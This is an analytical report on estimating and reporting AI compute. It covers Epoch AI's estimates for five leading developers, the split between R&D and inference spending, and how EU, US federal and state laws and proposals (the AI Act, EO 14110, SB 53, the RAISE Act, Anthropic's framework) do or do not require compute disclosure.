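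### Totals that mix AI with other computing

Trade statistics that combine AI chips with other chips can be badly misleading. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, from the trade-data site OEC, tracks world imports under the customs code for processors and controllers, which covers the chips in laptops and cars as well as AI chips. These imports fell by 15% in 2023, from $356 billion to $304 billion. Over almost the same period, Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing products rose from $11.3 billion to $38.9 billion. Total imports fell even as the AI boom began, because companies that had bought too many ordinary chips were using up their stocks.

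Some national computing totals have the same weakness. Official figures for China's computing power cover ordinary servers and supercomputers as well as AI chips, though the government has also published the AI part separately. The combined figure can hide how fast AI computing is growing. Suppose a country has 200 units of ordinary computing and 50 units of AI computing, measured at 16-bit speed. A year later it has 180 units of ordinary computing and 120 of AI computing. The national total has grown by 20%, from 250 to 300, while AI computing has risen to 2.4 times its earlier level.

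The choice of number format affects the total's growth rate even if the statistician never changes the format. If the same country had measured its AI chips at 8-bit speed in both years, they would have counted for 100 units and then 240. The total would have risen from 300 to 420, or 40% instead of 20%, with the same machines. The faster format gives AI chips more weight in the total, so they have more influence on its growth. Publishing the AI figure separately solves this problem, but that figure would still need to be split into tiers.

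## Company disclosures: who uses the compute, and for what

Chip sales show how much computing power exists, but not who uses it. To estimate who does, researchers rely on what AI developers reveal about their electricity and cloud bills and, in a few cases, on the accounts developers publish before selling shares to the public. In May 2026 Epoch AI used such evidence to estimate that the five developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In September it published fuller models in its AI Chip Users explorer, which covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

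### From gigawatts to chips

Of the five companies, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time. The data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips each year as Nvidia sold, after a short delay. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s is equivalent to about 1,210 H100s. OpenAI's mix averages about 920 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

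The 90% range is 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other building power, which would reduce the estimate to just over 1 million. It also separately estimated the number from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the hourly price of renting a chip, and got 1.64 million, which is close to the first estimate.

Anthropic's power figure comes from its rival OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates from this figure that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that roughly half of the power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide fewer H100-equivalents per megawatt than Anthropic's other chips.

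Anthropic's reported spending doesn't fit this estimate very well. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, although it had 74% of OpenAI's power according to the memo. A *Wall Street Journal* report based on Anthropic's draft prospectus, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $7.3 billion for the year, which raises the ratio only to 45%. Anthropic may have paid less for its chips, or received much of its capacity late in the year. A very low estimate is unlikely to be right in any case, because one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, already had about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

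Epoch AI estimates SpaceXAI's compute mostly by adding up the chips at the two Colossus sites. For the laboratories inside Google and Meta, it estimates how many chips the parent company has running and then guesses the laboratory's share. The table gives its median estimates in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 (90% range) | Growth | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
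| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 4.5× | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 3.8× | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 5.7× | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 4.0× | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | 3.1× | Chips at known sites |

The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been the largest user. Epoch AI gave a slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI, 615,000, when it launched the explorer.

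If chips take one quarter to come online, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 11% of that compute, and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had 22%. If chips take two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and the three companies' share was 30%. These results match the 20–30% range that Epoch AI gave in May.

With the shorter delay, the five developers together had about 38% of the world total. A longer delay would lower that total, but it would also lower the estimates for Google's and Meta's laboratories, because the two companies would have had fewer chips running. After adjusting for this, the five developers' share with the longer delay is about 47%. Their share is therefore more likely to be under half, but errors in the estimates could mean it is higher.

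Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown of the remainder. Likely users include smaller language-model developers and companies running freely downloadable models, and likely uses include AI for recommendations, video, biology and robotics.

### OpenAI's growth and the world's

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. OpenAI's share therefore rose by about a third, which the world total alone doesn't show. If its share was 11% at the end of the year, it was about 8% at the start.

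The size of the shift depends heavily on the estimate for the end of 2024, which is 384,000 H100-equivalents based on OpenAI's power figures but 506,000 based on its cloud bills. If cloud bills are used for both dates, OpenAI's compute grew only 3.2-fold and its share hardly changed. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they apply to the end of each year, whereas an annual bill must be converted into a year-end rate of spending. That is a good reason, but the shift is still less certain than the fourfold figure suggests.

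Anthropic's apparent 5.7-fold growth is weaker evidence. Epoch AI based the 2024 estimate on spending and the 2025 estimate on power, so some of the growth may come from the change of method. Anthropic's reported cloud bill grew only 2.7-fold.

Epoch AI's illustration of how quickly such a shift could continue, in which Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's compute, uses growth of fourfold a year for the two companies and threefold for the world. If the companies' compute grows by a factor of g each year and the world's by G, their share doubles in:

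T = ln 2 / ln(g / G) years

With g = 4 and G = 3, T is 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5. Small changes in either rate have a large effect:

| Growth of the two companies | Growth of the world's stock | Time for their share to double |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years |
| 3.24×, OpenAI's growth by cloud bills | 3× | 9 years |
| 4× | 2.67×, if chip sales grow 2.5-fold after a year in which the stock tripled | 1.7 years |

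The illustration also assumes that Anthropic keeps pace with OpenAI and that both companies can obtain the chips. Other companies hold much of the existing capacity under long contracts, although a developer can sometimes take it over, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1. The result also depends on the starting share, which Epoch AI put at 15–20%. Starting at 15% would give about 63% after five years instead of 84%.

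Some evidence supports these rates for 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. The large cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, which Epoch AI thinks is enough for the world's compute to grow two- to threefold. The rates are speculative beyond 2026. If the two companies used up the spare capacity, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion.

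*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, had also projected that compute would become more concentrated, with the leading company's share rising from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 9% around the end of 2025 and 20% at the end of 2027. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were 8.7% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, very close to the forecast.

### Research and serving customers

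A developer's total also does not show the split between research and development (R&D) and inference. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents that the company had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research, which brought the R&D total to $5 billion. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

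The table adds figures for other companies from press reports and share-listing documents. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
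| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI calls its 2025 figures for Anthropic somewhat speculative because they come from second-hand reports of the company's accounts. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, provides firmer totals. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier.

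Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how those totals divide between serving paying customers and training, research and internal use. Over the year, total spending grew 3.8-fold, while spending on serving customers grew 2.3-fold and spending on the other uses grew about 4.9-fold. The share spent on serving customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%. A reader who saw only the total could easily have attributed most of the increase to Claude's popularity, since revenue rose 14-fold over the same period.

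"Internal use" includes Anthropic's employees running Claude, so the R&D figure covers more than experiments and training. The low share for serving may partly reflect a shortage, because Anthropic also reported that customers wanted more compute than it could supply. The prospectus doesn't give the company's capacity in gigawatts or the share of each type of chip, so these sums can't be converted into H100-equivalents with any precision.

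### Final runs within research spending

Most R&D compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $480 million on final runs in 2024, or 9.6% of its R&D compute spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimate. Epoch AI assumes that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The ranges' geometric midpoints give a cost of about $390 million. Even at the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, or 24% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute. The exact share of that spending that went to final runs is uncertain, but it was very probably a minority.

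The same ranges help to choose between conflicting estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. At 40% utilisation, the midpoints of the ranges imply about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. This is within the larger estimate of 2–5 × 10^26 and about four times the 6.4 × 10^25 in Epoch AI's list of models.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) tested whether the pattern holds outside OpenAI. They took R&D compute spending from the listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai, then estimated the cost of the final training runs from the FLOP used for each released model, the likely utilisation and the price of a chip-hour. They matched each period's spending with models released about a quarter later.

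| Developer | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is higher largely because of one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models reduces the share to about 12%. That figure understates the share for MiniMax's other work, because the R&D total still includes research on Hailuo.

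Epoch AI's separate breakdown of MiniMax's spending gives $142 million for nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for a twelve-month period that includes those nine. If the twelve-month figure is too low, final runs made up less than 22.6% of spending. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its disclosed spending covers compute bought from other companies but not the cost of its own hardware.

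Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this explanation, but Z.ai doesn't. With only three companies and such wide margins of error, the comparison is poor evidence either way.

Shares of spending also differ from shares of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between runs. Suppose final runs take 10% of the spending at 40% utilisation, and other research takes the remaining 90% at 20% utilisation. At the same price per chip-hour, the final runs would account for 18% of the FLOP.

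A report that covered only final training runs would have included about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If OpenAI had doubled the rest of its R&D compute, its total R&D compute would have risen by 90%, but the reported figure would not have changed. GPT-5 is probably a real example, since Epoch AI thinks its final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's while OpenAI's research spending was rising. The figure for final runs is more useful for estimating what it would cost a competitor to copy a model, because the competitor could skip many of the experiments.

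Little is known about how the rest of R&D compute is divided. In his forecast, Dean's best guess was that OpenAI used 40% of its compute in 2024 for training runs, 20% for synthetic data and 4% for research experiments. The 40% is far above the 7% for released models, partly because it includes attempts at the next generation of models. The developers haven't published figures that would settle the question.

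### Inside Google and Meta, and on partners' servers

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, which is a poor guide to how much compute Google's and Meta's AI laboratories use. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks about 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work, including running its Gemini models, used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

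3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million

Only the even split between cloud and internal use comes from Google, and it didn't specify whether it was measuring power, money or chips. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's capacity. If the cloud business takes half, that leaves 10% for all other internal AI, including search, advertising and consumer versions of Gemini. Epoch AI finds the two figures hard to reconcile.

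Meta uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements. Industry analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that this took 50–60% of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory uses 33% to 80% of the company's running compute, and calls the range "vibe-sy". Meta could shift a large amount of compute from recommendations to frontier research without outsiders noticing.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own customers, and estimates of each company's compute may not count this computing consistently. Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's figure because Anthropic pays for it, and it made up roughly 10% of the company's total. The figure for OpenAI probably excludes the equivalent at Microsoft, which could be as much as 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that 25% would give OpenAI about 1.8 times as much compute as Anthropic, instead of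 1.5 times.

Either rule can make sense. OpenAI can't move Microsoft's servers to research, so they don't affect how large a model it could train. A government that wanted to know how much computing runs OpenAI's models would need to count them.

None of these sources divides compute by the capability of the models. OpenAI uses its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for small, cheap models as well as its best ones, and Epoch AI has no firm definition of which uses count as "frontier AI". The explorer also leaves out Chinese developers, some of which build strong models with much less compute. Z.ai's R&D compute spending in the year to June 2025 was about 4% of OpenAI's in 2024. By October 2026, Epoch AI ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best model with downloadable weights on its index of cyber capabilities, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Z.ai may have been spending much more by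 then, but it would still be missing from a table of the five largest American users.

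## What laws require developers to report

Few laws require developers to report how much AI compute they use, so estimates of who uses it rely on leaked memos, court testimony and share-listing documents. Since 2023, governments in the EU and US have put compute thresholds into several rules, but mostly to decide which developers have safety duties. Such a rule can apply to a developer without requiring it to report its compute.

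### The EU's two thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The notice is due within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of the developer learning that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate the total before a large pre-training run begins, so a notice can arrive while the model is still in training. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means a compute estimate.

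The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer can argue otherwise when it notifies the Commission, which then decides. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Act doesn't require the list to include compute figures, so the public could know that a model is in the top tier but not whether its training compute was near the threshold or a hundred times higher.

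Under the Commission's lower threshold, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Its developer must keep technical documentation that includes training compute, training time and energy consumption. The EU's AI Office sees this documentation only if it requests it. Developers of most freely licensed open models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

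Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on duties of its own only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the threshold but came out in 2024, so Meta has until then. The AI Office's records could therefore grow in 2027 partly because developers are finishing the paperwork for older models.

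### Executive Order 14110 and its quarterly reports

For about 15 months, the US federal government had reporting rules that covered hardware as well as models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, set these rules under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests.

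For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as proteins or DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. The protein model ESM3 was well above this threshold, at just over 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used about 35 times as much compute as ESM3 but was below the general threshold. The order therefore had different tiers for different dangers, and a list of the models it covered would not have been a list of the largest models.

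The order also required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had fast enough links and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that speed would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

Whether a cluster meets the threshold can depend on the number format. At the H100's exact 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s from the earlier conversion performs 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second, just short of the threshold. At the 8-bit peak, it is almost twice as fast as the threshold requires. The order didn't specify a format, so the cluster could have fallen on either side of the threshold.

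In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of these reports. Each quarter, US companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, including those they planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company that had reported such activity and then stopped would have had to confirm for the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. Officials could then have distinguished companies with no activity from those that had failed to file, which they would need to do to compare totals over time.

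Commerce expected no more than 15 companies to be above the thresholds. It never finalised the proposal, and President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025. If the scheme had survived, officials could have added up the capacity of all large clusters every quarter, but they would not have known how much of it went to training, because the cluster reports would have covered how much computing the clusters could do, not how they were used.

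### Country caps on chip performance

The AI Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, would have required officials to keep a running total of chips by country. The rule divided countries into three groups. The US and 18 close allies faced no cap, and countries under US arms embargoes, including China, faced a near-total ban. Most of the remaining countries could each import chips up to a fixed total.

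The cap used a unit called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 the two formats give almost the same result:

16-bit: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Measuring the H100's speed at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision doubles its FLOP/s but leaves its TPP unchanged. TPP is therefore a steadier unit for comparing totals over time, although, like H100-equivalents, it ignores memory and the links between chips.

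Each capped country could import 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. But a single buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and those chips didn't count towards the cap. Thirty such buyers could have imported about 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the country's three-year allowance.

Large cloud companies could apply for a separate status that limited where they placed their AI computing power. They could place no more than 25% of it outside the US and the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies with this status had to keep at least half in the United States. To comply, a company would have needed an up-to-date total of its AI computing power and a breakdown by country. A report by tier would need the same kind of accounting, with capability tiers in place of countries.

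The rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind it and not enforce it. The department said it would issue a replacement, partly because the country groups had strained relations with governments subject to the caps.

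### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. All of these developers must publish basic information about a new model when they release it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They must send the same office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

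None of these documents has to include the model's training compute. If a developer released a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP one year and one trained with 2 × 10^27 the next, it would have to produce the same kinds of reports both times, and California wouldn't learn from them that compute had grown tenfold. From 2027 the state will publish combined, anonymous figures for safety incidents, but the law doesn't require similar figures for compute.

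*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. A state could have good evidence about whether a company follows its safety framework and still know nothing about how the company divides its compute.

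New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, its final version uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, describes safety frameworks and reports on new models as already required by New York law, but those duties don't apply until 2027.

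The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. It would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. To know whether it was covered, a developer would have had to add up its compute spending across a whole tier of models. The later switch to a revenue test made that calculation unnecessary.

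SB 53 also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic backed the state's transparency bill, SB 315, along with the California and New York measures.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Anthropic similarly described SB 53, when it took effect, as formalising what responsible laboratories already did voluntarily. This probably helps explain why the state laws do not require developers to report compute figures. Leading developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks but had mostly stopped publishing how much compute their models used.

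### Voluntary review under the June 2026 order

At the start of June 2026, the White House issued an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It called on developers to submit advanced models to the government for voluntary review (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

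Officials who test a model can judge it by what it does rather than by its training compute. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP can break into well-defended computer networks, testers could discover that, even though the developer would not have to report the model under any of the general thresholds above. In exceptional cases, the European Commission can make a binding decision that a model below 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it can consider test results, the model's size and how many people use it.

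Tested capability is harder to turn into a total. Two models that both pass a hacking test may differ a hundredfold in training compute, so officials would also need the compute figures to say how much compute the top tier used. Because the US review is voluntary, a fall in submissions might only mean that fewer developers chose to take part.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon argued that the order should go further. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

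### The dispute over a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal aimed mainly at the US federal government. It would cover a developer only if it met both of these conditions:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP of training.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

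These developers would test their models for the four risks Amodei named and publish an overall risk report at least every six months. They would report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days and give outside evaluators access to their most capable models.

By mid-October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would put the framework's ideas into legislation. Developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and evaluators registered with the department would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The government could block a model only through a federal judge, and only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term danger of causing over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries.

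David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the threshold. He wrote in a post on 17 October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but argued that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces the post.

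Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei published an essay calling for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, which is roughly 10^27 FLOP. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so the rules would protect them from competition. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean article sympathetic to his view, quotes him as arguing that a startup that fine-tunes an open model of 10^25 FLOP would "presumably" take on all the duties.

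Under the framework's financial test, a startup with $20 million in revenue and a small research budget would have no duties, however large a model it fine-tuned. In this respect the framework is lighter than California's law, which requires some disclosure from every developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. Anthropic's draft bill is private, and public descriptions of it don't make clear whether it keeps the financial test in the same form. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill is aligned with the framework.

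Sacks's word "eventually" is more convincing. Inflation adjustments would raise the $500 million figure slowly, while revenue from AI is growing fast. Many software companies could pass it within a few years by adding AI to products they already sell. It would then matter a great deal whether fine-tuning a large open model counts as developing one, which the framework doesn't define. A rule like the Commission's, which counts fine-tuning only if it uses a minimum share of the original compute, would solve most of the problem.

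Anthropic says it based the framework's thresholds on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. It adds that this amount may fall, which could make a capability threshold more sensible, and it would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year. Falling requirements would also weaken Sacks's objection. Developers could match a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today with 10^25 in about 4.2 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or in about 2.6 years if it improved sixfold. Amodei has acknowledged that in 2023 and 2024 the form of the risks was too unclear for detailed legislation. He thinks that has changed, and cites the effect of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on cybersecurity.

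OhmyNews argues that a threshold of 10^27 would be enough to regulate the frontier companies. Sacks's figure for leading models is plausible, but their developers haven't published the compute. But if the leading models are close to 10^27, the choice of what to count could put any of them above or below the threshold. The states' threshold of 10^26 would leave more room for error without being as low as 10^25.

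Neither side is arguing about how much compute developers should disclose. The framework's risk reports cover capabilities, threats and safeguards. Outside evaluators who learned proprietary details such as a model's size and cost would have to keep them confidential.

In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, it would require large frontier developers to report serious safety incidents and would block states from regulating the development of frontier models. Trahan and Obernolte have also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. The News International mentions a separate Senate draft on catastrophic risks.

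### Lists of models and totals by tier

Most of these rules apply once a particular model or developer passes a threshold. None requires an authority to publish total compute by capability tier, and some do not even produce a list of models with their compute.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main trigger | Compute information for the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Model above 10^25 FLOP | An estimate for each notified model, and files on smaller ones by request |
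| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Model above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data; cluster above 10^20 per second | Capacity of each large cluster |
| Commerce proposal, 2024 | Never finalised | Training run above 10^26 operations; cluster above 10^20 per second | Quarterly reports on both |
| AI Diffusion rule | Rescission announced in May 2025 | Chip exports | Cumulative chip performance for each capped country |
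| California's SB 53 | In force | Model above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | In effect from January 2027 | Model above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | None required |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | Model above 10^25 FLOP and a financial test | None specified |

The two clear exceptions both concern hardware, and neither is in effect. The cluster reports would have shown how much capacity was in large clusters, and the Diffusion rule would have produced cumulative totals by country. Neither would have separated the computing for the most capable models from other computing.

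Of the rules in force, the EU's come closest. The AI Office could add up the compute in the notices it receives to get a training total for models above 10^25 FLOP. Suppose developers notified it of five models in a year, totaling 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The office still couldn't tell whether that was a large share of AI computing, because nobody has to report the total for smaller models, most experiments or inference. Final training runs made up only about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024.

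Some pending US measures would collect other information. The Great American AI Act would have the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics add questions about AI use to federal surveys. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei supports a bill to track Nvidia's AI chips more closely after they are sold abroad. At the end of November, lawmakers were negotiating whether to include it in a defence bill that had to pass by year-end.

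## Proposals for tiered reports that can be compared over time

No government or international body seems to have adopted a scheme for reporting compute by tier, but researchers have proposed several of the parts it would need. Some propose fuller reports on individual models, others propose registers of chips, and a 2025 draft treaty combines the two.

### Itemised reports from developers

Casper and colleagues want each developer to give regulators an auditable report that itemizes a model's compute and cost and justifies every estimate and exemption. They borrow the idea from financial accounting, where companies regularly send records to government bodies. Officials could then spot errors, and companies would take more care knowing that someone might check. Regulators or standards bodies would publish guidance on estimation methods, acceptable error and report format.

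Their example of a misleading single figure is the direct development cost of under $6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave for its model DeepSeek-V3. They say V3 learned from a stronger DeepSeek model, R1, and that the figure left out the cost of training R1, which the company hadn't published. An itemised report would list that cost separately, even if it had to be estimated.

Casper and colleagues set no thresholds or tiers, and they leave open whether rules should apply to single models, families of similar models or developers. Others could build tiers from the reports they propose, because the separate lines can be added up under any counting rule. But if a law required these reports only above 10^26 FLOP, they would provide no data for tiers below that threshold.

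Other papers suggest what the lines of a report might be. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) proposes a standard table for a final training run, listing the chip model, number of chips, duration, rate of hardware usage, and the data centre's type, efficiency and location. It argues that a carbon figure alone is not enough because readers can't reproduce it. The same is true of a FLOP figure. Chips, duration and utilisation are most of what the hardware-based formula needs, so a reader could use this table to recalculate an old total under a new rule. This would work only if "hardware usage" meant the share of peak speed, not the share of time the chips were busy.

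*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that frontier companies report their compute separately for pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. The aim is to detect whether AI systems are taking over AI research. If a company's own use of its models grew much faster than its customers' use, automation would be a more likely explanation than ordinary growth. This breakdown would cover the large part of a developer's compute that figures for final runs leave out, but it divides compute by purpose rather than capability. The figure for external deployment would combine the cheapest chatbot with the best model on sale unless the company also split it by model.

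### Registers of chips and their owners

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a register in which chip makers would report how many high-performance chips they produced, the chips' specifications and where they went. Inspectors would compare the entries with factory logs, customs documents and the records of large buyers. Such a register would replace much of the guesswork in Epoch AI's sales estimates.

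*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a register in which producers, sellers and resellers would report each chip transfer, possibly with a digital identity for every advanced chip. Governments could also share limited, aggregated information about data centres and cloud computing jobs in their territory. Only this last part of the register would show how the chips were being used.

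*OHGOOD a coordination body for compute governance* proposes an international non-profit organisation that would keep a register of AI chips and their owners. It would also record rentals, to capture changes that a list of only owners would miss, such as Anthropic's takeover of the capacity at Colossus 1.

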